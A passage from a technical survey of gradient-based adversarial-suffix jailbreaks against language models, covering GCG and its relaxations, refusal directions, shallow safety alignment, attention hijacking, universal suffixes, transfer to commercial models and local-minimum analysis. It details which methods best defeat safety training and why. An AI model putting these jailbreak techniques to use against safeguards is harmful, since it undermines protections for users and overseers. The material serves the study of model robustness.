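| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The predictions were probably rough, because in a related attack on Qwen2.5-3B's embeddings the cosine similarity between predicted and true gradients was only about 0.4 (1 means the same direction). GCG can tolerate such errors because it checks the exact loss before each swap. The experiment shows that the search can work without exact gradients, but it may still need gradient information, since the formula was learned from true gradients.

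Longer runs do better on Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues ran standard GCG for 20 times as many steps and got 47.7% on the same model and benchmark, and 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, a model from February 2026. Their scoring was more generous because it counted the best of ten suffixes for each request.

A cleaner test of whether gradients matter would keep GCG's exact loss checks and replace its shortlists with random tokens. Ciosek and colleagues did not run this test, since their random baseline involved no search. *ADAPT* compared GCG with a simplified form of BEAST, which takes its proposals from the model's own next-token probabilities and uses no gradients. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features and BEAST on 43.6%, so gradients gave only a modest advantage over another source of proposals on that task.

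### Replacing tokens with mixtures

A continuous relaxation replaces each token with a weighted mixture of vocabulary items, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps and avoid the errors of long jumps. At the end, the search has to turn each mixture back into a single token, usually the one with the largest weight.

GBDA and PEZ, the two earlier optimizers that produced none of the exact strings in Zou and colleagues' tests, work with continuous vectors. GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over tokens at each position and draws nearly discrete samples from it. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that nothing in this procedure pushes the distribution itself toward a single token. The distribution can therefore end up spread over several tokens, none of which works alone.

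Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rises sharply when a search converts a weighted mixture of tokens to a single token. A mixture with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has a squared distance of about 0.55 from its highest-weighted token, compared with only 0.005 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05 (own calculation). They also found a problem with methods that compute the weights through a softmax, such as GBDA. The gradient for each token is proportional to its current weight, so a token whose weight has fallen close to zero can hardly recover, even if it would now help.

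PEZ avoids mixtures by rounding to real tokens before every model run. It then uses the gradient at those tokens to update a continuous copy of the suffix. Unlike GCG, it does not compare the exact losses of many possible replacements, so it is probably prone to errors from long jumps.

Later relaxations control the rounding error during the search. Geisler and colleagues limit how widely each mixture spreads across tokens, round the mixtures to tokens at every step and keep the rounded suffix with the lowest loss. In one run, their method narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens to about ten per position. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. These rates come from phrase matching, which can overstate success.

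Hu and colleagues instead start with mixtures of many tokens and narrow them as the model predicts more of the target tokens correctly. With this gradual narrowing, the method succeeded on 99.8% of requests for Vicuna and 96.2% for Llama-2. When they kept three tokens in every mixture throughout, it succeeded on 98.5% for Vicuna but none for Llama-2. The method also relied on combining gradients from many steps. With only the current gradient, success on Llama-2 fell to 4.0%, further evidence that a single gradient is a poor guide.

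On the harder test of producing exact strings, the relaxed search did better than GCG on two models and worse on the third.

| | GCG | Relaxed search | Relaxed search, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The combined method was best on all three, although it used about a third less computation than GCG alone. Hu and colleagues explain that their relaxed search takes large steps and slows down once the loss is low. A short GCG run can then finish the search by testing real tokens one swap at a time.

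## What inside the model the search exploits

The relation between the losses of neighbouring suffixes must come from how the model processes text, and researchers have studied three possible causes. Refusal may depend on a few directions among the model's internal vectors, safety training may change little beyond the first words of a reply, and successful suffixes may draw the model's attention away from the request. None of the experiments measured solution density or correlation length, so any conclusions drawn from them about the loss landscape are inferences.

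### Refusal directions

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position, and each layer updates it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a vector that controls refusal. For each of 13 open chat models, they took the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each token position just before the reply. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that controlled refusal best in a separate test.

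If $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length 1 and $x$ is an activation, the following operation, called ablation, removes the direction from the activation:

$$x' = x - (\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the activation has a component of 3 along the direction, and ablation leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along it (own calculation). When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and position, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the vector at a single layer increased refusals, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

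The refusal direction only partly controls whether a model refuses. On HarmBench, removing it from Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the model's standard safety instructions in the prompt, but only 22.6% with them.

Arditi and colleagues also tested one adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen-1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the activations just before the reply aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. The adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. This is thin evidence about suffixes in general, but the refusal direction is not limited to older models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts one in much the same way from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model.

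Refusal may involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. They then looked for independent directions, where removing one hardly changes how strongly the others appear. On Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the single direction found by averaging.

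To test whether text can suppress such a direction, Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffixes for doing so. The resulting suffixes did suppress the direction, and they succeeded on 36% of requests, about the same rate as removing the direction directly. The search was also lowering the target loss, so the suppression may not account for all of these successes.

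If refusal depends on one direction, a suffix only has to push one number below a threshold. Suppose random suffixes shift this number by normally distributed amounts, and success requires a shift of ten standard deviations. Then only about one suffix in 10^23 would succeed. But if each of the suffix's 20 tokens contributed separately and equally, a search could settle the positions one at a time, and about one token in 80 would be good enough at each position (own calculations). The scores of suffixes that differ in one token would have a correlation of 0.95, and the search would be easy even though successful suffixes are so rare.

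Even with a single direction, tokens may not contribute separately, because many layers of processing lie between the tokens and the activation. One could test this by replacing random tokens and recording how far the activation moves along the direction, but nobody appears to have published this measurement. It is also unclear how having several directions affects the density of successful suffixes, which would be higher if suppressing any one direction were enough and lower if a suffix had to suppress them all. The results on Gemma-2-2B suggest something in between.

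The search may be unable to exploit a direction or feature that researchers can find. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified internal features linked to refusal in two models, but GCG was ineffective on both.

### Safety training and the first words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

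Writing the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue changes how often it gives harmful answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but only 2.1% when the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version almost never gave harmful answers on its own, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first 40.

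Shallow training would leave most of the target loss unchanged. Suppose it lowers only the probability of the first target token, from 0.5 to one in 100,000. The loss rises by ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If training had lowered the probability of every token in a seven-token target by the same factor, the loss would have risen by about 76 (own calculations). Shallow training should therefore leave many more successful suffixes than training that acts on the whole reply. We can infer little about correlation from shallowness, because it describes the model's output, not how that output responds when one input token changes.

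To test the account, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Harmful continuations after five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. However, half of the time the training used ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so some of the fall in GCG's success may come from stronger refusals at the first token rather than later in the reply.

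*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a larger effect from a different method. With it, models refused almost every time even after thousands of tokens of harmful text, and attacks including GCG succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. This also fits the view that shallow refusals help the search.

The shallow-alignment account explains how a search avoids refusals more fully than how it gets useful answers. Zhu and colleagues seldom got useful answers even when the target phrase was already written into the reply. Safety training may also be growing less shallow in some models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as shallow, but its training method spreads the change from safety training over a passage in which the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to answer.

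### Attention drawn away from the request

In a transformer's attention layers, each token position takes in a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier positions. The weights add up to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen-1.8B. These components normally attended to the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix.

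*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested this idea on many more suffixes, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. A chat system inserts a few template tokens between the user's text and the reply to mark where the reply begins. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. For most suffixes, blocking this path defeated more than 60% of the attacks even when a compliant opening was already written, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

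In the reverse experiment, the researchers paired failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into the part from the suffix, $y_s$, and the part from everything else. The suffix's dominance is

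$$D_s = \frac{y_s \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 0)$ and everything else contributes $(1, 2)$, the output is $(4, 2)$ and the suffix's dominance is 12/20, or 0.6 (own calculation). GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreaks. The request's contribution almost vanished in the later layers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a request has 15 tokens, the suffix has 20, and the model attends equally to all of them. The suffix then gets 57% of the attention, and every token has a score of zero before the softmax that sets the attention weights. Replacing one suffix token with a token that scores 4 raises the suffix's share to 83%, and replacing a second raises it only to 89%. If one token in 1,000 had such a score, about 2% of random suffixes would contain at least one (own calculations). Attention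 capture could thus be common, and each swap could bring a visible gain until the suffix had most of the attention. However, the first such swap would change the search objective abruptly, making the landscape more rugged there.

Attention capture alone is not enough for success, since some failed suffixes also had high dominance. The three accounts probably describe steps in one sequence. A suffix that takes attention from the request weakens the refusal direction just before the reply, which makes a compliant opening more likely. Shallow training then does little to stop the model from continuing. Arditi and colleagues observed the shift in attention and the weakened refusal direction together, but only for one suffix on one model.

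### Suffixes optimized against the refusal direction

If refusal depends on a direction, an attacker could search for a suffix that suppresses the direction instead of one that lowers the target loss. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. One version of their loss measured the refusal direction at a single layer and position, and another averaged it over all layers and positions.

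They concluded that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single site, and that refusal is therefore distributed across the model. In the abstract of their workshop paper, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, they had concluded the opposite and described refusal as "causally localized". An earlier course paper, *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), also favoured the single site. The table compares the course paper with the 2026 version by the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase and the share that HarmBench's judge classified as harmful.

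| | No refusal phrase, 2025 | No refusal phrase, 2026 | Judged harmful, 2025 | Judged harmful, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| Suffix against a single site | 82% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix against all sites | 75% | 91% | 0% | 1% |
| Direction removed by hand | 98% | 98% | 56% | 62% |

The conclusion reversed because the all-sites result rose from 75% to 91%, while the single-site result hardly changed. Between the two versions, the researchers changed the requests used to optimize the suffixes. They also changed the all-sites loss to use one refusal direction for all layers instead of a separate one for each. Either change could explain the rise.

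The judge's figures do not support the reversal, since the single-site suffix did slightly better in both versions. They do not support the original conclusion either, because the rates are very low and each comes from a single suffix and a search of only 200 steps. Most of the suffixes' apparent successes were replies that merely lacked a refusal phrase, as 39% of replies did without any attack.

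More importantly, a search's success with a given loss is weak evidence of where refusal is located. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over all sites may simply give the search better gradients. A more direct test would remove the refusal direction at one site at a time and compare the results with those of removing it everywhere.

In the same project, Kehe and colleagues ran a separate, relaxed search on Google's Gemma 3 models. It avoided refusal phrases in 58% of replies from the model with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and none with 12 billion. The researchers later suggested that larger models might spread refusal over more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported more refusal directions, but nobody has shown that this is why the search failed on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

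### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works on many requests is called universal. All three accounts help explain why universal suffixes exist, because none depends much on the details of the request. If harmful requests push activations in the same direction, a suffix that pushes far enough the other way will work on all but those that push hardest. A suffix that captures attention will do so regardless of the request before it.

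A suffix can be universal even when it was optimized on only one request. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes with greater dominance tended to be more universal, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers. When they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention capture, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma-2, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. The rise on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 suggests that attention capture helps cause universality.

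Zou and colleagues searched for a universal suffix by lowering the total loss over 25 requests. On Llama-2, the resulting suffix worked on 88% of those requests and 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes optimized for a single request succeeded only 56% of the time. This is surprising, because a suffix that works on many requests should be harder to find than one that works on a single request.

One possible explanation is that averaging the losses across requests smooths the landscape. Suppose the loss for each request is the sum of a part common to all requests and a part specific to that request, with equal variances. If the correlation between suffixes one swap apart is 0.9 for the common part but only 0.1 for the specific part, it is 0.5 for a single request's loss. Averaging over 25 requests cancels most of the specific parts and raises the correlation to 0.87. If both parts had the same correlation,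 averaging would not change it (own calculations).

Zou and colleagues' other results give little support to the smoothing explanation. AutoPrompt used the same combined loss, but on Llama-2 it did worse with a shared suffix than with separate ones. Arditi and colleagues list HarmBench results in which shared suffixes also did worse than separate ones on every model that has figures for both.

| | One suffix per request | One shared suffix |
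|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 36.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 83.5% | 75.5% |

These comparisons do not rule out smoothing, since a shared suffix has to work on many requests and could do worse even on a smoother landscape. But they show that the 2023 advantage on Llama-2 does not hold generally. That advantage may also have been partly luck, because suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on, and the 84% comes from a single suffix while the 56% comes from 100 separate searches.

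Extra computation is another possible explanation. Scoring a suffix on 25 requests takes 25 times as many model runs as scoring it on one. But GCG still tested only 512 suffixes per step, so the extra runs made each score more informative but didn't let the search test more suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG to optimize either one shared suffix for ten requests or a separate suffix for each request, with equal total computation. They repeated this three times per model. At least one of the ten separate suffixes was more universal than the shared one in all three repeats on Qwen2.5, two of three on Llama-3.1, and none on Gemma-2. The comparison favours the separate suffixes because the best of the ten is chosen after testing, but it shows that optimizing one suffix for several requests is not always the better use of the same computation.

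Adding requests in stages may matter more than averaging over them. Zou and colleagues started with one request and added another only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This worked better than using every request from the start, which would be surprising if averaging were the main benefit. Adding requests in stages lets each new search begin from a suffix that already works on similar requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly started from a suffix found for an easier request. Each added request also changes the objective during the run, which could help a search that has stopped improving.

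Researchers could separate these explanations by running the staged and unstaged versions many times, with the same number of model runs for each, and by measuring the correlation of single and averaged losses along the same random walks. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

### Transfer between models

Zou and colleagues also optimized suffixes on several open models at once and tested them with 388 requests on commercial models they could not search directly. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

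| | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna models | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The rate on Claude 2 corresponds to about eight successful requests (own calculation). The PaLM-2 figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any complied.

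Shared training data may explain part of this pattern. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it was probably more similar to GPT-3.5 than to Claude. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by training similar copies of other models and checking whether suffixes transferred better to the originals. They found that suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than other suffixes when averaged over several commercial models. That average does not show whether resemblance to Claude improved transfer to Claude itself.

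Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. In a run on four open models, the loss fell steeply during the first half and transfer to commercial models improved. In the second half, the loss flattened and transfer declined. The division into common and specific parts could also explain this, if applied to models instead of requests. Early swaps may lower the part of the loss that the models have in common. Once those gains run out, the search can still lower the loss by exploiting peculiarities of the models it is using, even if this makes the suffix less effective on other models.

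*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on all the models studied, the suffix property most strongly related to transfer was how far the suffix shifts activations away from the refusal direction. How closely the request itself lined up with that direction also mattered on some models. The researchers used these findings to make stronger attacks, which suggests the relation is more than a coincidence.

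Measuring such a shift requires access to activations, so an attacker cannot do it on a closed model. The high transfer rates of 2023 don't predict later transfer well, since it has been erratic between open models and short-lived on OpenAI's GPT models. A suffix found on one model may work on another because the two share a weakness, but a low loss on the first model is not enough to predict that it will.

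## Plateaus and local minima

The fourth premise of the landscape account is that traps are rare, or that the search can escape from them. A token search that has stopped making progress may have reached a suffix with no better neighbour. It may also be moving among suffixes with nearly equal loss, missing better neighbours, or lowering a loss that is now only weakly related to success. Most of what researchers know about traps comes from SAT, where scores are whole numbers and a computer can list every assignment on a plateau.

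### Benches, exits and minima

In *When Gravity Fails*, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz (1997) define a plateau as a maximal connected set of assignments that violate the same number of clauses. An exit is an assignment on the plateau that has a neighbour with fewer violated clauses. A plateau is a bench if it has at least one exit and a minimum if it has none. A minimum is local if a lower one exists.

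The three-variable formula used earlier to illustrate GSAT has a bench (a plateau with exits) but no local minimum. Six of its eight assignments violate exactly one clause, and single flips connect all six. Three of the six are exits, meaning that one flip satisfies the formula. A search that makes sideways moves can reach an exit from any of the other three.

Adding the clauses (*a* or not *b*), (*b* or not *c*) and (*c* or not *a*) creates a local minimum, even though the solution satisfies all three. The table shows the effect (own calculation).

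| *a* | *b* | *c* | Violated before | Violated after | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 1 | 1 | local minimum |
| false | false | true | 2 | 3 | exit |
| false | true | false | 1 | 2 | exit to the local minimum |
| false | true | true | 1 | 2 | exit to the solution |
| true | false | false | 1 | 2 | exit to the local minimum |
| true | false | true | 1 | 2 | exit to the solution |
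| true | true | false | 1 | 2 | exit to the solution |
| true | true | true | 0 | 0 | solution |

When all three variables are false, every flip now makes the score worse. GSAT has to flip something, so it makes *a* or *b* true, and the best next flip undoes that change. It alternates like this until it restarts. It could escape by violating only one extra clause, but it would have to pass up the best flip and move sideways instead, for example by making both *a* and *b* true.

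### Measurements on random 3-SAT

Frank and colleagues measured how common such traps are on formulas with 100 variables and between 380 and 460 clauses. For each number of clauses, they generated 1,000 random solvable formulas. They ran GSAT on each until it reached an assignment with a chosen number of violated clauses, from zero to five, and then listed every assignment on its plateau.

About 85% of the plateaus with one violated clause were minima, however many clauses the formula had. Minima were less common among plateaus with more violated clauses. In formulas with 430 clauses, the minima at one violated clause had a median size of 48 assignments, but 35 of the 900 had more than 1,000, and some had as many as 10,000. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times as large as minima, but most benches had many exits, so Frank and colleagues concluded that minima obstruct local search more often.

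The minima were shallow. In a separate test on 1,000 smaller formulas, violating one more clause was usually enough to escape one, but an exhaustive search sometimes had to check tens of thousands of assignments to find the right clause.

The frequency of minima is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. Frank and colleagues also built formulas from ten groups of ten variables, with only a few clauses linking the groups. When these formulas had many clauses, a smaller share of their plateaus were minima than in ordinary random formulas, yet GSAT took considerably longer to solve them. Their minima were 5 to 10 times larger, and their benches had proportionally fewer exits.

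Even without local minima, a search slows down as it nears a solution. Gent and Walsh followed GSAT on formulas with 500 variables and 2,150 clauses. The initial climb lasted 112 flips on average. Early flips fixed four clauses at a time, later ones three, then two, then one, and each phase lasted about twice as long as the one before. After the climb, most flips left the number of satisfied clauses unchanged, and GSAT had about 50 equally good flips to choose from. On formulas with 100 variables, the climb took about 23 flips, and tries worked best when limited to about 250 flips. A full-length try therefore spent about 90% of its flips on plateau search (own calculation).

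Gent and Walsh conjecture that during this phase the chance of an improving flip is proportional to the number of violated clauses left. For $n$ variables and $u$ violated clauses, their fitted curve gives a chance of about

$$\frac{u}{0.57\,n}.$$

With 500 variables, roughly one flip in 28 improves the score when ten clauses remain violated, and one in 280 when only one remains (own calculation). A flattening curve is therefore no evidence that the search is trapped, because it may just have fewer violated clauses left to fix.

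### Traps that a search never meets

*Circumspect Descent Prevails in Solving Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Alava, Ardelius and colleagues, 2008) introduced ChainSAT, a local search that never accepts a worse score, so any local minimum, however shallow, would trap it permanently. Yet it solved large random formulas in time roughly proportional to their size, as long as they did not have too many clauses. This surprised the researchers because it meant the search had reached no local minima on the way.

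The result does not contradict the figure of 85%. Frank and colleagues studied small formulas near the satisfiability threshold and measured the plateaus that GSAT reached by always taking the best flip. ChainSAT ran on larger, less constrained formulas, and it does not look for the best flip. How often a search falls into a local minimum depends partly on the route it takes, so counting the minima in a landscape would not be enough to determine how often that happens.

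### Flat ground in a token search

Frank and colleagues thought plateaus were unlikely in problems with real-valued scores, such as the target loss. Plateaus can still appear in a token search in three ways.

If a search scored suffixes only by whether they work, all failing suffixes would tie, and nearly the whole space would be one plateau. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* writes the attacker's real problem in this form, as finding a suffix for which a judge's verdict on the reply is 1 and not 0. The plateau would be a bench, meaning that it has exits (failing suffixes next to a successful one), but these could be extremely rare. If one 20-token suffix in 2^100 succeeded and the successes were scattered at random, only about one failing suffix in 2 × 10^24 would be an exit (own calculation).

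Rounding also creates ties. If a program stored the loss in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, it would have only 128 possible values between 1 and 2, about 0.008 apart. Many swaps that change the loss by less than that would seem to have no effect. Computing the loss at higher precision removes these ties.

The third way does not require ties. If the best available swaps each lower the loss by only 0.0001, a search behaves much as it would on a plateau. Such a region can be measured as a connected set of suffixes whose losses all fall within a fixed band, say from 0.50 to 0.51. The band has to be fixed because, if neighbours only had to differ by less than 0.01, a long chain of them could run all the way down to zero loss. Nobody appears to have measured how large these near-plateaus are for the target loss, or how many exits they have.

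### Stalls and true local minima

A search can also stall at a suffix that is not a local minimum, because it has not tested the better neighbours. This can easily happen with GCG, which tests few neighbours at each step. The pseudocode in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) picks the position of each test swap at random, while the version in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* takes the positions in turn. Either way, with 512 tests per step and 20 positions, each position gets about 26 tests on average, while the shortlist has 256 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000 (own calculation).

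Suppose 100 of a suffix's 639,980 neighbours have a lower loss. A random sample of 512 neighbours would miss all of them 92% of the time (own calculation). A search that kept sampling neighbours of this suffix would probably find one within 50 steps. But if all 100 were missing from the shortlists, it would never find one, because the shortlists depend on the gradient, which doesn't change while the suffix stays the same.

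This second kind of stall is a particular risk for versions of GCG that keep the current suffix when no sampled swap lowers the loss. The original algorithm moves to the best sampled swap even if it raises the loss, so it gets new shortlists at every step. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes GCG as continuing from the lowest-loss suffix found so far, so it can stay at one suffix for many steps.

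A direct check would tell these cases apart:

1. Compute the exact loss of every shortlisted swap at the suffix where the search halted. There are 5,120 of them, as many as GCG tests in ten steps. If any is better, the search was unlucky in its sampling.
2. If none is better, compute the exact loss of all 639,980 neighbours. If any is better, the shortlists were at fault.
3. If none is better, the suffix is a true local minimum for single swaps, unless a neighbour ties with it, in which case the check has to continue from there.

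The full scan takes about two and a half times as many evaluations as a 500-step run (own calculation), which is practical for a sample of halted runs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ran a similar scan on reward models, which score replies. It tested every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer, but used GCG for longer answers because there were too many to list. Scanning the neighbours of a 20-token suffix takes 20 such passes through the vocabulary. A smaller sample cannot replace the full scan, because even if 10,000 random neighbours all turned out worse, there could still be about 190 better ones (own calculation).

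Nobody appears to have published this scan for a jailbreak search, so claims that GCG gets stuck in local minima rest on indirect evidence. *ADAPT* provides some of the best, from running GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 mostly difficult features of Gemma-2-2B. Runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. The researchers took this as a sign that GCG falls into different local minima depending on its random choices. But runs that stalled before reaching a local minimum would produce the same pattern, and these runs tested only 32 swaps per step, while a ten-token prompt for this model has about 2.6 million possible single-token swaps (own calculation).

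The same project tried to smooth away local minima by penalizing unnatural text in the score. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. If narrow minima were holding the search back, the penalty did not remove them.

*Claudini* offers mixed evidence on how much escaping plateaus and local minima matters. Most of the AI agents' progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search stalled, such as changing some tokens at random. One of these ideas was part of the method that reached 80% on the safety classifier. On random targets, however, the best method with such random changes reached an average loss of 0.37, while the best one without them reached 0.12. The agents had tried about twice as many settings of the method without them, so the comparison is imperfect, but an inability to escape was evidently not that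 method's main limitation.

### Tokens that hardly matter

Landscape researchers call a change neutral if it leaves the score the same. Sideways moves in GSAT are neutral, and they help because they can lead to an exit from the plateau. In a token search, a position would be neutral if the choice of token there had almost no effect on the loss. A single neutral position would give a 20-token suffix up to 31,999 neighbours with nearly the same loss, or 5% of its neighbourhood.

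In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that a suffix could do without. They multiplied the embedding at each position by an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and added a penalty that pushed the weights down. Weights stayed high where the token helped keep the target loss low. The method deleted tokens whose weight fell below a threshold, and restored them if the loss rose. The table shows the average share of tokens it removed from GCG suffixes for 50 AdvBench requests.

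| | 20-token suffixes | 30-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.8% | 9.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Average | 4.1% | 7.5% |

The method shortened one suffix from 30 tokens to 18, the most extreme case, but on average it removed less than one token out of 20 and about two out of 30 (own calculation). The average success rate stayed at 77% for the 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the 30-token ones, a difference well within chance. Mu and colleagues measured success by looking for keywords, which can overstate it. The 30-token suffixes began with extra exclamation marks as padding, and some of the removed tokens may have been padding that the search had not yet used.

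Most positions in a finished suffix therefore seem to matter, and very few are free like a SAT variable that appears in no clause. Successful suffixes may still be common, because a necessary position could accept a thousand different tokens, and deleting a token doesn't test whether others would work in its place.

It also does not show how much neutral moves help the search. A neutral move helps only if it changes the effect of later swaps. If a position had no effect whatever the other tokens were, changing its token would leave the same improvements available as before. Detecting whether a neutral move helps would require making the swap and then counting the better neighbours again.

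### Accepting worse suffixes

Simulated annealing is a standard way to get out of local minima. The search sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is and on a setting called the temperature, which usually falls during the run. Tan and colleagues added a form of it to GCG. Their version draws the shortlists partly at random, favouring tokens with better gradients. It then chooses the next suffix at random from the tested ones, with probability

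$$P(s_b) \propto e^{-\Delta_b/T},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is how far the loss of suffix $s_b$ lies above the lowest loss in the batch and $T$ is the temperature. If three suffixes have losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.50 and the temperature is 0.05, the search picks the first 73% of the time, the second 27% of the time and the third almost never (own calculation, with invented figures). As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes GCG's usual choice of the best.

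The earlier comparison with standard GCG used the lower of two temperature settings. The table adds the higher setting, which doubles the temperature for choosing suffixes. All figures are for Llama-3.2-1B on AdvBench.

| | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GCG | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Annealing, lower temperature | 73.6% | 37.8% |
| Annealing, higher temperature | 66.9% | 31.8% |

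Annealing makes the search more varied by design, but it did not produce more harmful replies. The higher temperature lowered their rate by eight points, about twice the typical variation between runs. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect tuning to improve them.

If local minima were the main obstacle, accepting worse suffixes should have helped. But the experiment tests this only weakly because it reports success rates, not losses, and annealing may have found lower losses that did not lead to more harmful replies. Standard GCG also already has some of annealing's randomness, although Tan and colleagues call its steps fully deterministic. Random restarts are another way to escape local minima, and they raise separate questions about how running times vary.

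### Low losses without compliance

A search can also reach a very low target loss without getting the model to comply. In that case, the loss is a poor measure of compliance, and a better search would only find such suffixes sooner.

In GCG runs on Llama-2-7B, Liao and Sun found that some suffixes with a low total loss failed because most of the remaining loss fell on the first target token, so the model opened with a refusal. *Don't Say No* (2024) calls this "token shift". It tested 50 suffixes taken at regular intervals during a run and found that the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate.

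Many suffixes work even though their loss is higher than the lowest GCG found. For 30 requests, Liao and Sun tried every suffix that GCG had tested during its search, not just the one with the lowest loss, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. The success rate rose from 20% to 77% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 100% on Vicuna. For each successful request, they found an average of about 12,300 different successful suffixes on Llama-2 and 46,200 on Vicuna, or roughly 5% and 36% of all the suffixes tested (own calculation).

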